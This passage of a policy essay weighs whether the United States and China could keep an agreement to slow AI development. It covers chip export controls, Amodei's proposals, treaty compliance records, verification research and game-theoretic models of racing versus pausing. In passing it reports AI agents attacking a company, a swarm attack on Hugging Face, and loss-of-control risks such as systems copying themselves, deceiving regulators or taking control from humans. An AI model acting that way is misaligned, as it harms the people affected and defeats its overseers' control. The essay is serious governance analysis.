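Amodei has made the best-known case for both denying China chips and slowing down. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling AI chips to China to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea, a comparison eWeek used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he argued that keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he saw some chance of it on biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want a huge bioterrorist attack. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when the world set the rules.

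These remarks are not fully consistent. If chips for China are like warheads for North Korea, no promise from Beijing could justify selling them, and they are useless as an offer in talks. But if they are a bargaining advantage, there should be some concession that would persuade Washington to sell them.

By September Amodei wanted a much more definite slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps:

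1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously.

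He says this would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. Elsewhere in the essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

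Amodei has modest hopes for agreement with China. In remarks quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, he hoped that Trump and Xi could agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A joint speed limit on AI progress was a longer-term aim, which he thought would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomes the planned incident hotline and describes the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He does not propose offering China chips in exchange for restraint.

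A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that fearmongering would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, argued that the plan aimed to blunt China's advance and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same article, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, also favoured cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone. The controls serve Anthropic's business because it competes with cheaper Chinese models. This commercial interest does not make Amodei's claims false, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

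### Whose promises are worth more?

Dodge and Hochberg give the fullest version of the claim that China would cheat. They argue that American companies would more or less obey an international rule on AI because the law enforces treaties in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from a general slowdown because it is behind and could keep working in secret.

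Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion requires. Their examples from China are trade agreements, and they say Beijing took the benefits while using its power to prevent enforcement. Their arms control examples are Germany, which violated the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union. These two cases show that a determined government can cheat on arms limits and that other governments may let it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often China does so.

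Advocates of this view could have made a stronger case by citing recent Chinese conduct. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. In a trade deal of January 2020, China agreed to buy large amounts of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought less than 60 per cent of the agreed amount, though the pandemic explains part of the shortfall. In 2021 Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong.

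Nuclear testing is one case against this view. China stopped testing in July 1996, after a last series of explosions, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It accepted this limit while far behind, having carried out 45 tests against more than 1,000 by the United States. The treaty has never entered into force, and neither country has ratified it. In February 2026 the US government accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. Even if the accusation is true, China has gone three decades without the series of large tests that would have helped it most.

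Private companies can break the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, just as they could break an AI agreement. China ended nearly all its production of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, in 2007, ahead of its 2010 deadline and with money from an international fund. Some years later, air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions of CFC-11 from eastern China. Scientists published the evidence, Beijing cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen back.

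China seems to keep demanding promises more reliably when outsiders can see its conduct and when the government would gain little by cheating. It broke its word, or other governments say it did, where the conduct was easy to hide or where the Party's control was at stake. A programme to train a better model could be both hidden and very valuable to the state. Dodge and Hochberg may therefore be right about a strict limit on training, even though their claim about China's agreements in general goes too far.

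The American record worries Beijing for a different reason, which is that the United States often leaves its agreements. Dodge and Hochberg say that American institutions ruled out cheating on arms treaties while those treaties were in effect. But the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Some of these exits had a serious justification. Washington and its NATO allies had concluded, for instance, that Russia was violating the INF Treaty.

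The Iran deal is the hardest to defend on those grounds and the closest to a bargain over chips. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. A new president then brought the sanctions back, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. If the United States offered China chips in return for limits on AI, a Chinese official could fairly ask what would stop the next president from doing the same.

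Openly leaving an agreement usually does less harm than secretly cheating on it, because the other side knows to respond. But notice would not help China much if, during the agreement, it had neglected its own chip industry, which would take years to rebuild.

So neither government has much reason to rely on the other's good faith. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that a pact does not need trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If so, the quality of the inspections matters more than either country's reputation.

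### What a lead can secure if nobody trades it

The controls deny China chips no matter how it behaves, so they give Beijing no reason to follow a safety rule. They also give it a strong reason to invest in making its own chips. Bessent himself says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to hold China back, and to drop that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. Such a threat can work only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing, so it is a form of conditional access.

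Nuclear history gives their prediction some support. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it offered to give up its weapons once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while America still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that, in general, the closer a dangerous race is, the more sense a truce makes. On that view, a larger American lead would make an agreement less likely.

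Denying China chips also risks making it behave more like the enemy that supporters of the policy fear. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes steps to defend itself, its rival sees them as aggression and responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

Supporters of denial have a good reply to part of this. Controls can slow China without its consent, which gives the United States room to slow down too. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is eight months ahead and decides to develop AI at half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 16 months, and by then American AI is only eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. A country that slows down alone can delay its AI only by the length of its lead before its rival catches up. If chip controls hold China to three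 quarters of full speed, the same lead lasts 32 months and allows 16 months of delay.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so on these invented numbers denying China chips would give the United States enough time when it would otherwise have too little, but it would have no lead left at the end. To keep its whole lead, the United States could slow only as much as China does, to three quarters speed, and it would then take four years to gain one year of delay. Amodei's claim that the United States can gain time without losing its lead therefore depends heavily on how much the controls slow China, or on China agreeing to slow down as well.

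A second reply is that an advantage has to exist before anyone can trade it. In 1969 President Nixon's officials defended a new missile defence system partly by arguing that they could bargain with it, and in 1972 Moscow and Washington agreed to strict limits on such systems. This supports Fist and colleagues' claim that a longer lead would increase American leverage, but Nixon had to accept limits on the system to get the treaty.

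Finally, some agreements do not require the United States to trade anything for them. Bessent said the understanding on human control of military AI had nothing to do with competition, and the same could be true of an incident hotline or a ban on AI-made biological weapons. If China complied with such rules, it would be because they served its own interests, not because of the chip controls.

Anyone who hopes to trade the American lead for Chinese limits cannot wait indefinitely. Chhabra thinks there is almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips, and defends the controls as a way to use the years before it does. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, though they say an AI model wrote most of that part of their article. Whatever the true figure, an offer to sell American chips will be worth less to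 Beijing each year as China's own chips improve.

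## The view that shared dangers give both states reason enough to comply

Some people think the dangers AI poses to both countries can keep them in an agreement without any offer or penalty. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a contagious virus, people in both countries would die, whether the model was American or Chinese. Each government therefore has its own reasons to prevent such harm, and these reasons, unlike an offer of American chips, do not weaken as Chinese chips improve.

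The two states still need an agreement, because neither country's safety rules make the other's laboratories more careful. Under an agreement, each government would take precautions in return for the other doing the same. Supporters expect such an agreement to be self-enforcing, because a government that secretly broke the rules would also put its own people at risk.

A shared danger does not always give a state enough reason to comply. Every country suffers from climate change, yet most still burn coal and oil, because each keeps all the benefit of the fuel it burns and bears only part of the damage. A government could likewise fear an AI disaster and still cheat if a better model seemed very valuable and the added risk seemed small.

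Rivals have sometimes acted to reduce a danger they shared. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. The designs were also easy to accept, in large part because the Soviet Union did not have to give up any warheads.

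### Where the two countries' interests meet

| Risk or aim | Do interests coincide? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Yes | A false alarm could destroy both countries, and letting software decide on a launch offers little advantage |
| Attacks by non-state groups | Yes for biological weapons, partly for hacking | A disease spreads across borders, but hackers can choose to attack only one country |
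| Accidental cyberattack | Partly | Both want to avoid a crisis that nobody intended, but explaining an accident may reveal what a model can do |
| Loss of control | Partly | Both would suffer, but they may judge the risk differently, and both want the benefits of faster progress |
| Military advantage | No | An advantage for one is a disadvantage for the other |
| Censorship and political control | No | The Communist Party wants AI to protect its rule, and Washington objects to much of what that involves |
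| Market share | No | American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers |

Nuclear command is the clearest case of a common interest. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A computer with authority to launch might have fired in response. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither seems to have given up anything he wanted.

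Biological attacks by terrorists are nearly as clear a shared danger, since no government could confine an epidemic to its rival's territory. Hacking is less clearly shared because a government can tolerate or even hire criminals who attack only foreigners. In March 2025, for instance, American prosecutors charged employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, with hacking for China's police and intelligence services.

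OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July 2026. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether the US government was responsible, and both governments would have wanted a fast and believable explanation. But a full explanation would have revealed a lot to China about an unreleased American model. A government could also order a deliberate attack and call it an accident.

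Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Much of the case for this view depends on that risk, because an AI that nobody controlled would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. But nobody knows how likely such a disaster is. A government that puts the chance at one in ten will accept much stricter rules than one that puts it at one in a thousand, even if both fear the same outcome.

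Conflicting interests can affect the safety rules themselves. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese regulator would consider a model that criticises the Communist Party unsafe. A joint standard for testing models would have to leave such questions out. Companies in either country could also push for a safety rule mainly because it would be harder for their foreign competitors to meet.

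### What each side treats as a danger

A common danger gives two governments a reason to comply only if both believe in it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of shared belief in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They chose laws, standards and company papers and left out international declarations, to learn what each country says to its own people. They selected 430 passages, sorted them by risk, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

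They found strong overlap on two rather ordinary problems, AI systems that tell users too little about how they work and systems that are unreliable. On dangerous capabilities, the subject that matters most here, the overlap was only moderate:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** American documents discuss these often. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, mentioned them in a 2024 safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. A Chinese state research institute tests models on hazardous chemicals, but files the subject under illegal content, next to gambling and pornography. American officials ask how much easier a model would make it to build a weapon.
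- **Cyberattacks.** Both countries worry that AI could write malicious software.
- **Theft of models.** Both want developers to protect model weights.
- **Persuasion.** American companies list this as a danger. Chinese documents hardly discuss it in those terms, though Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public.
- **Loss of control.** Some Chinese documents raise it, but American ones do so far more often.

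The study is now rather old, as it uses documents collected in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Later Chinese documents treat loss of control more seriously. In September 2024, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that warns of future systems copying themselves, acquiring resources and trying to take control from humans.

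Some Chinese scientists had gone further by then. At an unofficial meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a statement that set out "red lines" for AI development. Siddiqui and colleagues mention two of these, that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval and should not deceive regulators. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of the country's most respected computer scientists. Some leading Chinese scientists therefore share the American fear of losing control of AI, but their views do not bind the Chinese government.

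### What Beijing says it wants

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 13 points, and only one is mainly about safety. In that point, China calls for timely risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, a system for testing AI, and international sharing of information about safety threats. Nothing in the plan would limit how large a model a company may train or what research it may do.

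Most of the other points are about spreading AI more widely. China wants help for developing countries, more open-source software, common technical standards and the removal of "technology barriers". It also wants global rules to be made mainly through the United Nations, where it can expect support from many developing countries. A newer plan from July 2026 has similar priorities, including better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

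The demand to remove barriers fits a long-standing Chinese complaint that American controls are a form of containment. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. That October his government launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. On this view, offering access in return for safety looks less like an incentive than like a condition on something China should be able to buy anyway.

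There is some evidence that China will discuss shared dangers while the chip controls remain in place. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the American rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access to chips. Three days later Xi still appealed to Trump for joint work on AI risks, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. But talking commits China to little, and He Weiwen, a Chinese researcher quoted by the newspaper, said the United States had to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

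American officials also distinguish shared dangers from competition. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes a dialogue meant to reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warns that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

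### Safety research that rivals could share

Even where both governments want safer AI, working together on it could help a rival. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful and profitable.

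Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of rivals working together on technical safety research. The work might speed up AI progress everywhere, or help one country catch up with the other. It might expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner could use it to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. They then assess four kinds of work for these risks.

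Verification research is a fairly good candidate for cooperation. For example, a method for proving how much computing went into a training run is unlikely to help anyone build a better model, because it confirms something the developer already knows. The method might still reveal details of a country's chips or data centres, and a partner could hide a flaw in it that would later let the partner fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

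Shared protocols are also relatively safe, because they mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. The two countries could define what counts as an AI incident and decide what each should report. They could agree on standards for protecting model weights without describing their own defences. The main risk is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour their own industry.

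Shared infrastructure is harder. A joint computing centre could run safety experiments, but scientists could use the same machines to build more capable models.

Testing dangerous models together is difficult for a different reason. Testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how dangerous it could be, and the methods for doing so can improve the model. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers now build such instructions into some products. Tests for cyberattacks or weapons can also require secret knowledge. Rivals could more easily share tests for bias or false information, but these are less relevant to the dangers that might lead the two governments to cooperate.

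Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A general account of how each side organises its tests would be fairly safe to share. The questions and methods used to measure whether a model can help make a pathogen would be much more useful and sensitive.

Bucknall and colleagues base these rankings on their own judgement, not experiments, and do not try to measure the benefits of each kind of work. Their findings suggest that the two countries could build the tools for checking an agreement before they were ready to sign one.

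### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

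They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

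OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, wrote that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, thought the letter played down how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

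The petition, like any other, attracted people who already agreed with it. Mowshowitz reproduces a count showing that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first day, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. The support of senior scientists is better evidence than the number of signatures, because they know the technology well and their companies profit from rapid progress. But they all work in the West, so we can infer little from their fears about how Chinese developers see the danger.

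The letter also only partly supports the idea that a common danger is enough to secure compliance. Its signatories believe in the danger, yet they still say that competition would keep each country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point about the companies. If the signatories are right, fear can lead governments to negotiate, but the governments will also need some way to check on each other.

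### What the two governments could prepare now

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations in response to the letter. IFP treats "pacing" as a plan for a danger that may never arrive. Governments would first decide which kinds of automated AI research were too risky and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. Overall progress might still be much faster than it is today.

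IFP proposes two tasks for the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. The first is to draw up common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The voluntary safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 are a modest precedent. The second is to discuss which verification technologies the two governments might use, and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. IFP also proposes that the United States build a data centre at home that lets outsiders check what happens inside it, and test the verification tools there.

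IFP's reasons resemble the argument from common danger. It estimates the American lead at only about eight months, and thieves could erase it by stealing a model's weights. IFP also says the computing power needed for a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of an American rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in about a year. Chinese developers would then face the same dangers as American ones, and an accident in China could harm Americans.

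But IFP does not rely on shared danger alone. It also wants tighter chip controls, which it thinks could raise American computing power from about 10 times China's to more than 100 times. One gap it wants Washington to close is remote access, the subject of the November rule that Beijing opposed. The plan therefore asks China to help design inspections while the United States tries to pull further ahead. That may be possible for guidelines and research on verification, but it would be much harder for a limit on training, which could lock in China's position when it was furthest behind.

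### Do states keep agreements without threats?

Lawyers and political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in general in the 1990s. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars who had both served in government, argued that states usually try to keep their agreements. They admitted that nobody can prove this with statistics, asking, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They offered the claim as an assumption that helps people design better treaties, and gave several reasons to accept it.

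Governments have limited time, so they do not constantly reassess whether a treaty still serves their interests. Officials turn the treaty into routine procedures, and anyone who wants to break its rules has to persuade colleagues who would rather follow them. States also agree only to treaties that at least roughly suit them. Before the 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer, American negotiators had to clear their position with a long list of departments and agencies. Such consultation can change what a government thinks its interests are. States also generally accept that they ought to keep their promises.

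When a state does fail to comply, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is often an unclear rule, a lack of capacity or a change in circumstances. They would rather clarify the rules, settle disputes, offer help and make each state's conduct easier to see than impose sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise and may not work.

This fits some possible failures of an AI agreement very well. Suppose China did not report a serious accident because the company responsible had hidden it from the authorities. Cutting off chips would do little to fix this, while better reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers might. The argument about official routines is less reassuring for secret military projects, which governments keep away from the officials who normally apply a treaty. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years in this way.

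Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good record of compliance might only mean that states choose easy agreements. They imagine a school board member who has supported cuts to music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse far less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She hears about equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

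They call the missing factor depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because a state gains almost nothing by breaking it, while a deep one tempts states to cheat and so needs a stronger threat to enforce it.

Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, each can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two rounds of trade. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even a threat to end the deal permanently can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the numbers they chose, but the need for stronger threats to support deeper commitments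 matters for AI agreements too.

The United States and the Soviet Union still faced threats when they limited their nuclear weapons, even though no outside authority could punish a breach. As the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, Downs and colleagues found that both countries expected a serious violation to bring retaliation, and that this helped them comply with some of their agreements. The treaties did not need to spell out the punishment, because each side could build more weapons if the other cheated.

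For AI agreements, Chayes and Chayes's argument applies better to light rules, and that of Downs and colleagues to demanding ones. An incident hotline or human control over nuclear launches would require little that either country would not do anyway. A ban on large training runs would make both give up something they badly want, and the shared danger would have to outweigh the temptation to break the ban every year it lasted.

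Supporters of this view have one good answer, which is that the depth of an agreement depends on what governments would do without it, and that can change. If both governments came to believe that the next generation of models might escape human control, each would want to slow down somewhat anyway, so a limit on training would require less change from them. Chayes and Chayes's point about negotiation matters here, because joint work on risks could help the two governments reach the same view of the danger before an accident leads them to it.

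Nothing suggests that China and the United States have reached that point. The measures Bessent describes are relatively easy, so even if both states carry them out perfectly, neither will learn much about whether the other would keep to a limit on training.

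## Whether a state gains more by complying or by cheating

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would hold only if each government expected to gain more by complying than by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large the penalty, how quick the inspections or how serious the danger would need to be to make complying the better choice.

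### Four payoffs

Suppose each state can either comply with the limit or cheat. That gives a state four possible results, and game theorists have a letter for each:

- T (temptation): it cheats while the other complies, and gains a secret lead.
- R (reward): both comply.
- P (punishment): neither complies, and the race continues.
- S (the "sucker's payoff"): it complies while the other cheats, and falls behind.

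With invented values, the payoffs to one state might look like this:

| | The other complies | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | R = 8 | S = 0 |
| It cheats | T = 10 | P = 4 |

If the other state complies, a state gets a payoff of 10 by cheating and 8 by complying. If the other state cheats, it gets 4 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better either way, so two governments that reason like this end up with 4 each when they could have had 8. Game theorists label these payoffs T (10), R (8), P (4) and S (0), and call a game in which T > R > P > S a prisoner's dilemma.

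In a stag hunt, R is greater than T. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. If T fell from 10 to 6, a state that expected the other to comply would want to comply too. But a state that expected the other to cheat would still cheat, so mistrust can ruin the agreement even when neither side wants to break it.

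Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about the size of T, the payoff to a state that cheats while the other complies. Supporters of denial think T is enormous, those who rely on shared danger think it is small or even negative, and supporters of conditional access want to reduce it with a penalty.

### Catching a cheat in time

States can keep an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose they choose every year whether to comply or cheat, and each will abandon the agreement for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Suppose also that each government values a payoff next year at only d times the same payoff now. The discount factor, d, is higher for a more patient government.

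A state that always complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k years, until the other side finds out, and P every year after that. Its total is

[T(1 − dᵏ) + P dᵏ] / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the invented values R = 8, P = 4 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/6, or 0.33, if T is 10. Since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ is 0.31, the other state has to catch the cheating within 10 years. If T is 40, the right-hand side is 32/36, or 0.89. Since 0.9¹ is 0.90 and 0.9² is 0.81, the other state has to catch it within one year.

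The same inspectors could therefore be good enough for one agreement but useless for another. One year is also very little time for AI, since 10,000 H200s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. The other side would have to discover such a run while it was under way or very soon afterwards.

A penalty can help when the future doesn't matter enough. Suppose the states meet only once, the other side catches a cheat with probability q, and a cheat it catches pays a penalty F. The cheat can expect T − qF, so complying is at least as good when

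F ≥ (T − R) / q

If the chance of detection, q, is 0.5, the penalty F must be at least 4 when the payoff from cheating, T, is 10, and at least 64 when T is 40. A penalty of 64 is eight times the value of a year of mutual compliance, and even perfect detection would only halve the penalty required. Losing access to foreign chips is one possible penalty, but a government that expected cheating to make it the world's strongest power might well accept that loss.

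### When cheating endangers the cheat

So far the only danger in cheating has been the other side's response. Now suppose that a secret training run also has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that reduces the cheating state's own payoff by 200. The expected value of cheating against a state that complies then falls from T to T − 200p. Complying becomes the better response to a state that complies once p is above 0.16 if T is 40, or above 0.01 if T is 10.

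Fear of a catastrophe and fear of a penalty add up. With T = 40, R = 8 and q = 0.5, the smallest penalty that makes complying worthwhile is:

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Penalty needed (F) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.16 or more | 0 |

A government that takes the danger fairly seriously, but not seriously enough to hold back on its own, may comply under a threat that would not have been enough if it took the danger less seriously. An agreement could therefore use both conditional access and shared danger, which makes the contrast between them less sharp.

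Fear of catastrophe deters a state less when its rival is already cheating, because the catastrophe may happen whatever the state does, and staying out of the race would leave it behind. With P = 4 and S = 0, joining the race gains the state 4, so staying out is the better choice only if a second project would add more than two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If only the first superintelligence matters, a second project may add almost nothing, so both governments could race even though both fear catastrophe.

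### How bad the disaster has to be

Researchers have built several models to find out which of these games the AI race resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use one of the simplest. They work at RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing a fast one wins with probability x, which is below one half, and if either country goes fast, both suffer a cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

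(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the expected gain from being the only one to speed up. With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, it is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost is below 16, each country races whatever the other does. If it is above 16, there are two stable outcomes: both countries keep a careful pace, or both race.

The game can change without a disaster becoming more likely. If the winner credibly promised to share the benefits, so that the loser got 60 instead of 20, the gain from speeding up alone would fall from 16 to 8. O'Keefe's proposal to share the benefits of AI could make compliance more attractive to a rival as well as to poor countries.

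*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more hopeful result. It gives a world where nobody builds superintelligence a value of zero, and compares winning the race with a catastrophe that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. If the catastrophe is n times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1/(1 + n). This threshold is 10 per cent if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

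How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, but it matters a great deal in the RAND model, because cooperation means something different in each model. In the LessWrong post, two cooperating states build nothing, so neither can lose to the other. In the RAND model, they build AGI carefully, and one still gets there first. A complete halt is therefore easier to keep than it first appears, as long as both sides believe in the danger. Under a lighter rule, such as a duty to test new AI systems, each state still has to worry about losing while it complies.

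### The state that is behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an earlier model in which several teams trade safety for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to one another. They also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Inspections could therefore encourage risk-taking if they reveal how good a rival's models are. Ideally, they would reveal only whether the rival is keeping to the limit.

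In that model a disaster can never be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption. They let two states either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, or pause to make it as safe as possible. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

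| What happens | Cost of catastrophe if the states are level | Cost if one state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states act alike. It can pause and probably still win, but the follower has a real chance only if it races while the leader waits. The United States is ahead, so on these figures China would be more tempted to cheat, even if its leaders were as honest as America's and feared a catastrophe as much.

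The table partly supports the claim that a close race favours a truce. At a cost of 2 or 3, evenly matched states could keep an agreement if they trusted each other, while a state far behind would break it. At a cost of 5, however, only evenly matched states still need trust to keep it. A large American lead could therefore make an agreement harder or easier to keep, depending on how much both governments fear a catastrophe.

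Uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built also favours compliance, because a race looks less attractive when there may be nothing to win. If the states are twice as unsure whether they can build it, the two limits for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Progress in AI could therefore weaken an agreement by removing the doubt, unless it also frightened governments.

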